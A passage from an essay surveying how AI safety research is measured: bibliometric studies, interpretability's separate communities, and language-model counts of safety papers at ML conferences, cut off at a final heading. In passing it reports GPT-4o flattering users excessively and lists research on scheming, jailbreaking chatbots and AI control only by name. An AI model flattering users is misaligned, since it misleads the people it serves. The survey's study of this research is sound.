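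Both studies found that the field was growing fast, and the keyword count rose markedly from 2015. Their other findings differ greatly. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed most to the growth, but it has no cluster of its own on the later map. Juric and colleagues' most common keywords for tools and techniques were "machine learning", on 3,052 papers, "classification" (2,089) and "deep learning" (1,910). The list of eleven also included decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth (929), and genetic algorithms (738), but not reinforcement learning. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*.

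The search terms explain much of this. A paper counted as interpretability research if its database record contained "interpretable" or "interpretability" and the phrase "artificial intelligence". A paper on readable fuzzy rules for approving loans could qualify even if it had nothing to do with AI safety. Papers on safe exploration had to contain the abbreviation "AI", which many reinforcement learning researchers have no reason to use. Papers on value alignment had to contain the word "ethics", so the search could easily miss purely technical work. The 90% figure covers only the papers that the searches found, so it doesn't reflect these omissions.

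Juric and colleagues' recommendations fit the later map better than their keyword counts do. They consider value alignment the most important topic in the long run, and expect reinforcement learning and methods for learning a reward function to be very important to it. They also acknowledge missing a considerable amount of interesting work on blogs and in their comments, and say that publishing there makes people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

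The map by Kirchner and colleagues is the better guide to what self-described alignment researchers work on. The keyword count covers a wider academic literature that uses some of the same words. Neither study measures how often safety papers cite each subfield.

### Linking posts to papers

Citation databases can track ideas through forum posts only if they index the posts and can recognise them in reference lists. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* criticised the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a larger site closely connected to it, for lacking an easy way to cite posts in academic papers. In the comments, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that generating a reference is easy, but that having services such as Google Scholar index the posts would be much more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that he had got his own website into Google Scholar by adding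 a few hidden labels to each page, such as its title, author and date.

In 2026, Yalvacer was still asking for a citation tool in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, and suggested that the lack of one helps explain why policy reports largely ignore research on the forums. One commenter offered to review and accept such a tool if anyone wrote it. Another thought it a bit awkward that references would sometimes list authors by username instead of real name. Usernames are a problem for maps of co-authorship too, since one of the most prolific authors on Kirchner and colleagues' map is known there only as "Diffractor".

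Google Scholar has listed some posts from the EA Forum, a forum for the effective altruism movement. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* thought that Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. Counts of links between posts are also incomplete. According to an answer to *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, LessWrong has no live count, only a one-time analysis from late 2023.

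Authors can turn a post into a paper, but that takes time and doesn't always work. arXiv's moderators rejected Nanda's analysis of how a small neural network learns arithmetic because it was a blog post, then rejected a version he had reformatted as a paper.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also combines forum posts and papers. It draws on a year of Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers, and sorts about 800 links to both together into research agendas. The reviewers say on the *Methodology* page that they tried automated clustering, but it "wasn't very good". They sorted the links by hand with some help from language models. The failed attempt is a reason to check what is in automated clusters before trusting them, but the reviewers describe it in too little detail for it to count heavily against Kirchner and colleagues' clusters.

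*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post from March 2026, describes a larger collection. Its author started with about 350 papers, found about 8,000 that cite at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to select the roughly 3,000 it confidently classed as safety research. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers, but its author acknowledges that it contains few forum posts. In the comments, a maintainer of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* said that the dataset's public copy was out of date, and the post's author planned to use that project's code to add more posts. The search followed citations from safety papers to the papers that cite them. Finding the field's sources would require searching the safety papers' own reference lists.

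The new Alignment Journal could make some of this work easier to trace, because it plans to give its articles DOIs, the permanent identifiers that citation databases use. Riedel, who co-wrote the 2020 bibliography, is one of its two managing editors. The journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers in 2026, and requires them to post a preprint on arXiv or a similar site. It especially welcomes work that connects alignment with other fields, including causal inference, decision theory, information theory and statistical physics. If theorists who now write for the forum publish in the journal, databases will be able to record what they cite, but their older posts will still be missing unless someone indexes them.

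## Interpretability research and its separate communities

Interpretability, the study of how to make AI systems understandable, is the largest topic in recent counts of safety papers. Much of the work appears on forums and company blogs as well as at conferences. Several groups of researchers began studying the subject separately. The newest group came mostly from the safety community, and some language-processing researchers complain that it has repeated their work without citing it. If they are right, reference lists understate how much language processing has contributed to safety research.

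### Where interpretability came from

One group studied image recognition. Its members visualised the inner layers of networks, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output.

Language researchers began looking for grammar inside neural networks around 2016. In probing, their best-known method, they feed sentences to a language model, record the numbers in one of its layers, and train a small classifier to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information, although the model may not use it. The field held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the ACL conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

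Research on explainable AI has a different audience, the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, but researchers seldom consult them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the Scopus database and found that only 0.7% of papers from the previous decade had tested their explanations on people. An earlier survey that it cites put the share at one in five, but covered only 300 papers from leading conferences.

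The mechanistic work began in March 2020, when Chris Olah and others at OpenAI started a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. They looked for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves. Some of them moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. They compared their work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer reconstructs readable source code from a finished program.

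These groups share several techniques. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares methods that trace a model's output to parts of the input, to training examples or to internal components. The three kinds of method developed largely independently, but all rely on gradients, linear approximations, or changing something and observing the effect.

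### Who cites interpretability papers

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much the rest of natural language processing uses interpretability research. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. It covers the papers published at the ACL and EMNLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, everything those papers cite, and everything that cites them.

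They identified 477 interpretability papers by conference track, the topic under which authors submit their work. Their definition is broad, covering any paper whose main aim is a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. It includes an entire 2023 EMNLP track on language modelling and the analysis of language models. For papers from elsewhere, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract.

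The classifier misses a lot of interpretability research. Mosbach and colleagues checked 556 papers by hand, and their scores imply that 68 of the 506 papers it had excluded were about interpretability. They regard this as erring on the side of caution, but it makes interpretability research look more widely used than it is, because citations from the misclassified papers count as coming from outside the topic.

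Fortunately, they repeated the count using only papers whose tracks they knew. Interpretability papers received 2,283 citations in this smaller set, of which 846, or 37.1%, came from other interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues emphasise that most of the citations came from outside the topic. But so did most of the papers, since interpretability makes up only about 7% of the roughly 7,000 papers with known tracks. One can correct for size with their figures:

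| Citing papers | Number of papers | Citations to interpretability | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 477 | 846 | 1.77 |
| All other tracks | about 6,500 | 1,437 | 0.22 |

Interpretability papers cite interpretability work about eight times as often as other papers do, and the observed-to-expected ratio is a little over 5 (37.1% divided by 7%). This tendency to cite their own topic is strong but probably ordinary, since interpretability is near the middle of the tracks by the share of citations that come from the same track.

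Some topics also cite interpretability research far more than others. Papers in the large language models track direct 11.2% of their references within the set to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% for sentiment analysis papers.

Mosbach and colleagues also calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. Interpretability's median was the second highest of any track, behind large language models. But the most influential interpretability papers are mostly cited as background, so a central position doesn't mean that other researchers depend on the findings. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic labels.

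To measure influence that citations miss, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Among those outsiders, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own research, and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 reported no influence on their work. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. People who worked on it or read a lot of it gave it less credit than others did. The results probably overstate its influence, because people who care about interpretability had more reason to respond.

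The study by Mosbach and colleagues covers little of the interpretability research that safety researchers do. They left out papers from the main machine learning conferences, and they acknowledge that a vast amount of mechanistic work appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's site. Their figures show what language researchers use from interpretability research, but don't measure what safety researchers use from natural language processing.

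### How "mechanistic" came to mean a group of people

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the newer community got its name. In the strict sense, a mechanistic explanation identifies the causes inside a network that lead from input to output. Induction heads are a standard example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B because some of its components find an earlier A and attend to what followed it. Many people use "mechanistic" more loosely for any study of a model's internals. Others use it for anything written by members of the mechanistic community, or for interpretability in general.

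Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted. The distinction made sense in computer vision, which then dominated machine learning. At ICML 2020, over three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the ACL's language-processing conferences. But when the circuits researchers moved to language models, they entered a field where people had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard this work on language models as a direct continuation of the earlier research.

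The newcomers differed more in background than in method. Many joined from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous advances. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and its members may have taken the language researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

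Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field shows how hard it had become to draw a boundary around mechanistic interpretability. Nanda wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Nanda classed this technique as mechanistic, but not a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues that uses it to locate and edit facts in a model. He also credited that paper with the technique, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Readers who learned about activation patching from the guide would probably cite the 2022 paper instead of the earlier work, which would make the technique appear two years too late in a citation network.

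Language researchers later began calling their own work mechanistic, partly because mechanistic research was popular with students and funders. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older tradition, and some of their evidence for the conflict comes from social media posts, but they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts, which suits a history of the word "mechanistic" but not measuring how separate the groups are.

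### The charge of reinvention

Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations left out about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Stephen Casper made the broadest criticism of this kind the same year in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence" on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that safety researchers had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research, and that he had often heard them advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much of the literature.

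Casper had helped write *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works. Of its 21 subsections on methods, he says, only one was about circuits and only four consisted largely of work by the safety community. Those numbers depend on how the survey divides up the subject, but they suggest that a reader of the forums would see only a small part of it. The survey mainly criticizes the whole interpretability field for producing few tools that engineers can use, and it doesn't accuse anyone of renaming ideas.

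Some of Casper's examples are weaker than others. He argues that explaining a network as a readable program is much like program synthesis, which researchers already know is very hard. Program synthesis means automatically writing programs that meet a specification. One commenter replied that safety researchers might well learn from that field, but that calling this reinvention was far too strong. Casper also considers detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. Another commenter objected that deception is a fuzzier category and doesn't always make a model behave very differently. A third thought that reframing old ideas was valuable in itself.

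### Entanglement and superposition

Casper's most detailed example is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and car wheels. Olah and colleagues described these neurons in 2017 and later called them polysemantic. They used "superposition" to describe how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a pattern of activity that overlaps with others.

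According to Casper, other researchers had been studying much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, when Bengio and colleagues used the word for features mixed together across neurons. In 2016, Arora and colleagues wrote about words with several meanings whose embeddings lie in "superposition". Casper found that the circuits researchers' articles of 2017 and 2020 mentioned the entanglement literature only once, without a citation, but he acknowledges that their 2022 work discussed it much more thoroughly.

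Three months after Casper's post, Olah (2023) made the circuits researchers' case for treating superposition as a separate idea in *Distributed Representations*, a note that does not mention Casper. Olah was answering a common question about how superposition relates to the older idea of distributed representation, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons. He claims no novelty and takes his examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural codes, but he argues that the older term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition.

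Suppose a network has to represent four colours and four shapes, which make 16 kinds of object, using neurons that are either on or off.

| Strategy | Neurons | How it represents a red circle | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 16 | The "red circle" neuron is on | Needs many neurons |
| Composition | 8 | The "red" and "circle" neurons are on | Confuses a red circle and blue square with a red square and blue circle |
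| Superposition | 4 | One of 16 patterns across all the neurons | Later layers cannot easily pick out the colour or shape alone |

Composition and superposition compete for the same space. A network with $m$ such neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network needs $2^n$ patterns, so

$$2^n \le 2^m, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad n \le m.$$

If only one feature occurs at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, and the limit rises to $n \le 2^m$. Four neurons can represent four features that combine freely, or 16 that never occur together. Real features fall in between. When most of them are absent most of the time, many combinations never occur, and the network can use the spare patterns for additional features.

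Research on disentanglement tries to match each neuron to one understandable concept. Research on superposition suggests that this may be impossible in an ordinary network because there are more concepts than neurons. The two literatures overlap, but they study different ideas.

The observation about neurons also began outside the safety community. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces it partly to academic research on vision, including a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They found that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The same paper introduced adversarial examples, so it contributed to both robustness and interpretability research.

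Casper is right that the early articles should have cited more, and he makes a good case that the new vocabulary kept people working on related problems apart. He doesn't show that the circuits researchers took the idea from the entanglement literature, and missing citations can't settle whether they did. A map based on wording would also tend to separate the two literatures, because they use different terms.

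### Closer together since 2025

Recent co-authorship suggests that the communities have moved closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brings together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, with academics from Harvard and MIT, including Casper. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) has Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach among its authors, along with Barez, who helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2024.

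Joint papers of this kind are weaker evidence than they look. The paper on open problems has more than 20 authors, many of whom may have worked together very little. Researchers also need less familiarity with each other's work to sign a shared list of problems than to run an experiment together.

The groups seem to agree about what is wrong with interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge it by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Räuker and colleagues asked for something similar in 2022, as did many respondents to the 2024 survey. The problem persisted in 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic work for AI safety, noted that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of one), while behaviour over a longer text remains hard to explain.

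Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the older interpretability community was increasingly calling itself mechanistic, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not widely adopted the term. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" would therefore miss some researchers who do the same kind of work.

A count of how often the two communities cite each other would be better evidence than shared authors or names, but none seems to exist. The closest substitute is a comparison of whole fields by Muntakim and colleagues. The links they traced between language, vision and machine learning papers favoured a paper's own field by a factor of 2.1 to 2.7, and language processing was comparatively isolated from the other two fields. That isolation could help keep the interpretability communities apart, because mechanistic researchers have preferred machine learning conferences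 to the language-processing venues that specialise in interpretability. But the comparison does not separate out interpretability papers, which may cross between fields more often than other papers do.

In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, also invited academics to a meeting on the field's next five years. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he drafted for the meeting, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He hopes that interpretability will eventually make AI safer, but thinks that recent gains have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users excessively. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits to find or fix the problem. If researchers take his advice, more interpretability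 papers will have aims unrelated to safety, and counting all of them as safety research will become harder to justify.

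## Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences

Two analyses from 2026 used language models to find and count the safety papers at major AI conferences. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the counts show how far safety research has spread beyond the forums and specialist groups. Both analyses cover the papers' topics and one also covers their authorship, but neither covers citations.

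*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, which uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, which is mostly about preventing advanced systems from acting against people's intentions.

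Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the same three conferences, AAAI, three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A DeepSeek model, instructed to include doubtful cases, picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second DeepSeek model then classified each paper by whether safety was its main goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Removing the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

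### From under 1% of papers to 8%

| Year | Safety papers, Tracker | Share | Safety papers, Silva and Oduro | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | not covered | |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | not covered | |

Safety's share of accepted papers is more informative than the number of safety papers because the conferences are growing so fast. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, 45% more than the year before (ICLR, 2026). Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers in the Tracker increased 83-fold, but the three conferences also accepted about 4.5 times as many papers overall, so safety's share rose 18-fold.

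The share of safety papers rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but that figure depends on only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model had missed three others that year, the increase would be about 19-fold. The more than fivefold rise since 2023 is much more reliable.

The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots became popular. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) estimates that generative AI's share of papers at leading machine learning and language conferences slightly more than tripled, from about 15% in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Safety's share rose sixfold over those years in the Tracker, but only from 9% to 12% under *Brainrot*'s much wider definition of safety.

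### What the papers are about

| Topic | What researchers do | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how models work inside | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Help models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
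| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people cannot easily check | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful, biased or unreliable outputs | no such category | 91 (4%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Monitoring | Watch for signs of misbehaviour | 53 (2%) | 18 (1%) |
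| Multi-agent safety | Study risks when several AI systems interact | 45 (2%) | 19 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of how ideal agents reason | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| All others | | 53 (2%) | 47 (2%) |

Silva and Oduro found that the mix of topics changed markedly between 2020 and 2025. Work on understanding models, nearly all of it interpretability, fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6%. Red-teaming, robustness, safeguards, alignment training and various evaluations together rose from 18% to 60%.

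There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so these percentages are easy to misread. Work on understanding models grew from 19 papers to about 417, and its share fell only because other topics grew faster. Agent foundations grew slightly, from six papers to about eight. The topics that now dominate grew from six papers to about 770.

This broadly fits Critch's forecasts of which areas would still be neglected in 2030.

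The Tracker starts with a different leading topic. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A difference in classification rules probably explains this. Silva and Oduro count robustness as safety research when it concerns language models or agents, but put the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability. Much of the earlier robustness research was about images, as CSET's clusters showed. The Tracker also has a reliability class, but its model seems to have classified more of this work as safety.

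Neither count groups the topics by machine learning subfield, but some connections are clear. Alignment training largely applies reinforcement learning to language models. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, puts learning from human feedback in the same category as inverse reinforcement learning.

Red-teaming and safeguards have more in common with computer security. In a typical study, attackers look for prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions and defenders try to block those prompts. Security researchers also study these problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and security, includes 14 on the safety of generative AI and 24 on the security of language models.

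The growing topics therefore connect safety with language models, security and reinforcement learning, but this doesn't establish where the methods came from. Automated searches for prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, for example, may draw more on earlier attacks on image classifiers than on language processing.

Some of the topics that people most associate with AI safety hardly appear. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers, or 1.3% of their safety papers, on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks and control (keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm). In the Tracker, the same four topics make up 101 papers, or 4.3%. Publishing habits must account for part of this, because neither count covers preprints, company reports, workshops or blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

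### Most of the growth came from outside safety organisations

The Tracker team searched the full texts of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders to find out who writes these papers. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers came from or were supported by a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, the figure was 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve, or 16%.

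The share of papers with a tracked connection fell even though the tracked groups' papers increased 30-fold, because papers without a tracked connection grew faster, from four to 804. The 2019 percentage is unreliable because it is based on so few papers, but the decline doesn't depend on it. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a tracked connection, so the share before 2026 must have been about a third.

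The Tracker team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%. But the list includes large AI companies, so the share from organisations that work mainly on safety must be smaller.

MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led 48 papers over the whole period. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Mila's total is somewhat inflated, because the team was less strict about crediting non-commercial organisations with leading a paper. Companies rank highest if any author's affiliation counts, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy was the charitable funder credited most often, on 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund on ten.

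Staff numbers also suggest that most of the growth came from people other than dedicated safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in an estimate from 2022. Safety papers in the Tracker increased more than 15-fold over the same three years. The staff estimates are rough because they are based partly on websites and published work. One commenter suspected from past revisions that the true total was 50–100% higher than the latest estimate. Even if it were double, staff would have grown only about fourfold, far less than the number of papers. Part of that gap may exist because dedicated safety researchers began submitting more of their work to conferences.

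Large general research institutions also lead ETO's much broader count of safety articles. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most, and Tsinghua University came fifth. ETO found that articles with Chinese authors increased by 365% between 2019 and 2024, far faster than those with American authors.

### New contributors or new labels

Machine learning as a whole may now feed safety research, or researchers may have started describing ordinary work as safety research. There is some evidence for both.

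The Tracker's language models compare each abstract with a definition, so a fashionable word shouldn't be enough to get a paper counted. Silva and Oduro chose this method over a keyword search partly because "alignment" can mean lining up images. A keyword count in PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found 503 language-model papers on alignment, human feedback or preference training at that one conference. If ICLR had the Tracker's average share for 2026, it would have only about 450 safety papers on all topics combined. The Tracker must therefore have left out many papers that use the vocabulary of alignment.

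Much of the work is also new. Researchers could not study how people get round a chatbot's restrictions, for example, until capable chatbots with restrictions existed. People already working on language, security and reinforcement learning had the skills to study these systems, and some probably did.

But the language models classified papers from only their titles and abstracts, which authors write to appeal to reviewers. Researchers who made a chatbot follow instructions could have described the work as better dialogue in 2019 and as alignment in 2025, and the models might classify the two papers differently even if the experiments were similar.

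Alignment training is especially hard to classify. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the history of the field up to June 2026, estimates that arXiv papers on human feedback, reward models and preference training rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. That is a 71-fold increase, compared with 11-fold for all safety papers (from 351 to 3,813). The post argues that these methods spread because they stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. If so, ideas moved in both directions between safety research and the rest of machine learning.

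Interpretability has a similar problem. Silva and Oduro count interpretability papers as safety research if they give general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if they study only toy models. A researcher could do such work out of scientific curiosity.

A paper motivated by a sincere interest in safety may not measure it, either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with models' general capabilities. Scores on alignment and scalable oversight tended to rise as models became more capable, whereas scores on bias and on resistance to adaptive attacks were much less closely related to capability. Reported progress on a benchmark that tracks capability may mostly reflect the use of a better model.

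Most of the growth probably reflects real research on new systems by people outside the established safety organisations. It is unclear how much of it would have happened without any concern for safety. The Tracker team concludes that the field should now focus on the quality and relevance of research instead of just increasing the number of papers and researchers.

Following authors over time would help to separate the explanations. Someone could take the 804 papers without a tracked connection, find what their authors published five years earlier and run both sets of papers through the same classifier. If many authors moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, and still cite the older work, then vision research supplied safety with both people and methods. If their experiments and references barely changed while their abstracts began to mention safety, relabelling would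 be the better explanation. The Tracker team suggests studying citations in future, but so far its data contain only topics, affiliations and funders.

### Checking the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of the papers to Gemma 4, a language model from a different family. The share of papers on which two models agree can be misleading if one answer is very common. If both models answered "yes" for 90% of papers at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

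$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the models judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paper is about ethics or safety at all | 98% | 0.89 |
| Which group of topics it belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |
| Whether it mentions harm to people or social groups | 85% | 0.70 |
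| Whether ethics or safety is more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |

The last three agreement figures are the same, but their kappas differ because chance agreement differs. For mentions of harm, chance agreement was about 50%, so the models achieved 35 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, a kappa of 0.70. For whether ethics or safety was more than a side note, chance agreement was about 72% because most papers passed that test. The models achieved only 13 of the remaining 28 points, a kappa of 0.46.

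That lowest kappa matters because the test reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, and Gwet's AC1, which is designed for such cases, is 0.79. Growth is much the same whether papers are counted before or after this step, so the trend is more certain than the total. The high kappa for topic groups supports the finding that topics changed.

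One of the two researchers also reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 cases (73%). The researcher sided with it in 29 of 34 cases on whether ethics or safety was more than a side note, but in only 12 of 30 on the initial sorting. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped, as one would expect from its instructions to include doubtful cases. The review did not cover papers on which both models agreed, so it could not catch mistakes they shared.

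Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Gemma is therefore a useful but not fully independent check on DeepSeek.

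For the same reason, the close match between the two counts only weakly confirms either one. Both counts used DeepSeek models. All 17 of the Tracker's topics are among Silva and Oduro's 19, and the four broad classes are almost the same. About 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, and the two counts cover most of the same years at those conferences. The Tracker team published its prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so others can check its labels, but it did not report a test like the one with Gemma.

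Silva and Oduro's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's labels is more independent, because Roytburg and Miller used a keyword search and a Google model. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but for only 27% of those they had labelled safety, mainly because Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly.

### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

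Silva and Oduro made their count to support an argument about race. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, definitions of AI safety do something similar. Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while most set no level of racial discrimination at which the company must act. Under these definitions, a harm has to be one that might affect everyone to count as catastrophe, so harm that Black people already experience counts as bias.

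They set out in advance what would count against their argument, such as safety papers using evidence from people and deployed systems about as often as ethics papers do. The results went the other way:

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
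| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Research on harm to Black communities relies on such evidence more often. Of the 77 papers that name those communities, 21% use evidence from participants, 19% from deployed systems and 14% from audits. Safety researchers who rely almost entirely on automated tests could easily miss the harms that these papers document.

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer evidence that depends less on the boundary between safety and ethics. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. The others include studies of toxicity filters and alignment training that disadvantage Black users, especially speakers of African American English. In those cases, methods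 meant to make AI safer caused the harm, so it is reasonable to ask why safety researchers would leave studying that harm to another field.

The comparison of methods would be stronger if the safety and ethics papers came from the same conferences. About a third of the ethics papers appeared at the three specialist ethics conferences, which may be more likely to accept interview studies and audits, whereas 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences. Comparing safety and ethics papers at NeurIPS or ACL alone would show whether the difference in methods comes from the researchers or from what the conferences accept.

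## The separation of AI safety from AI ethics, measured by shared authors and by references

Two studies have tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are, and both report a wide gap. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether papers in each field discuss the other. Neither study counts citations between the fields, so the results concern collaboration and attention more than borrowed methods.

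### Sorting papers and authors by keyword

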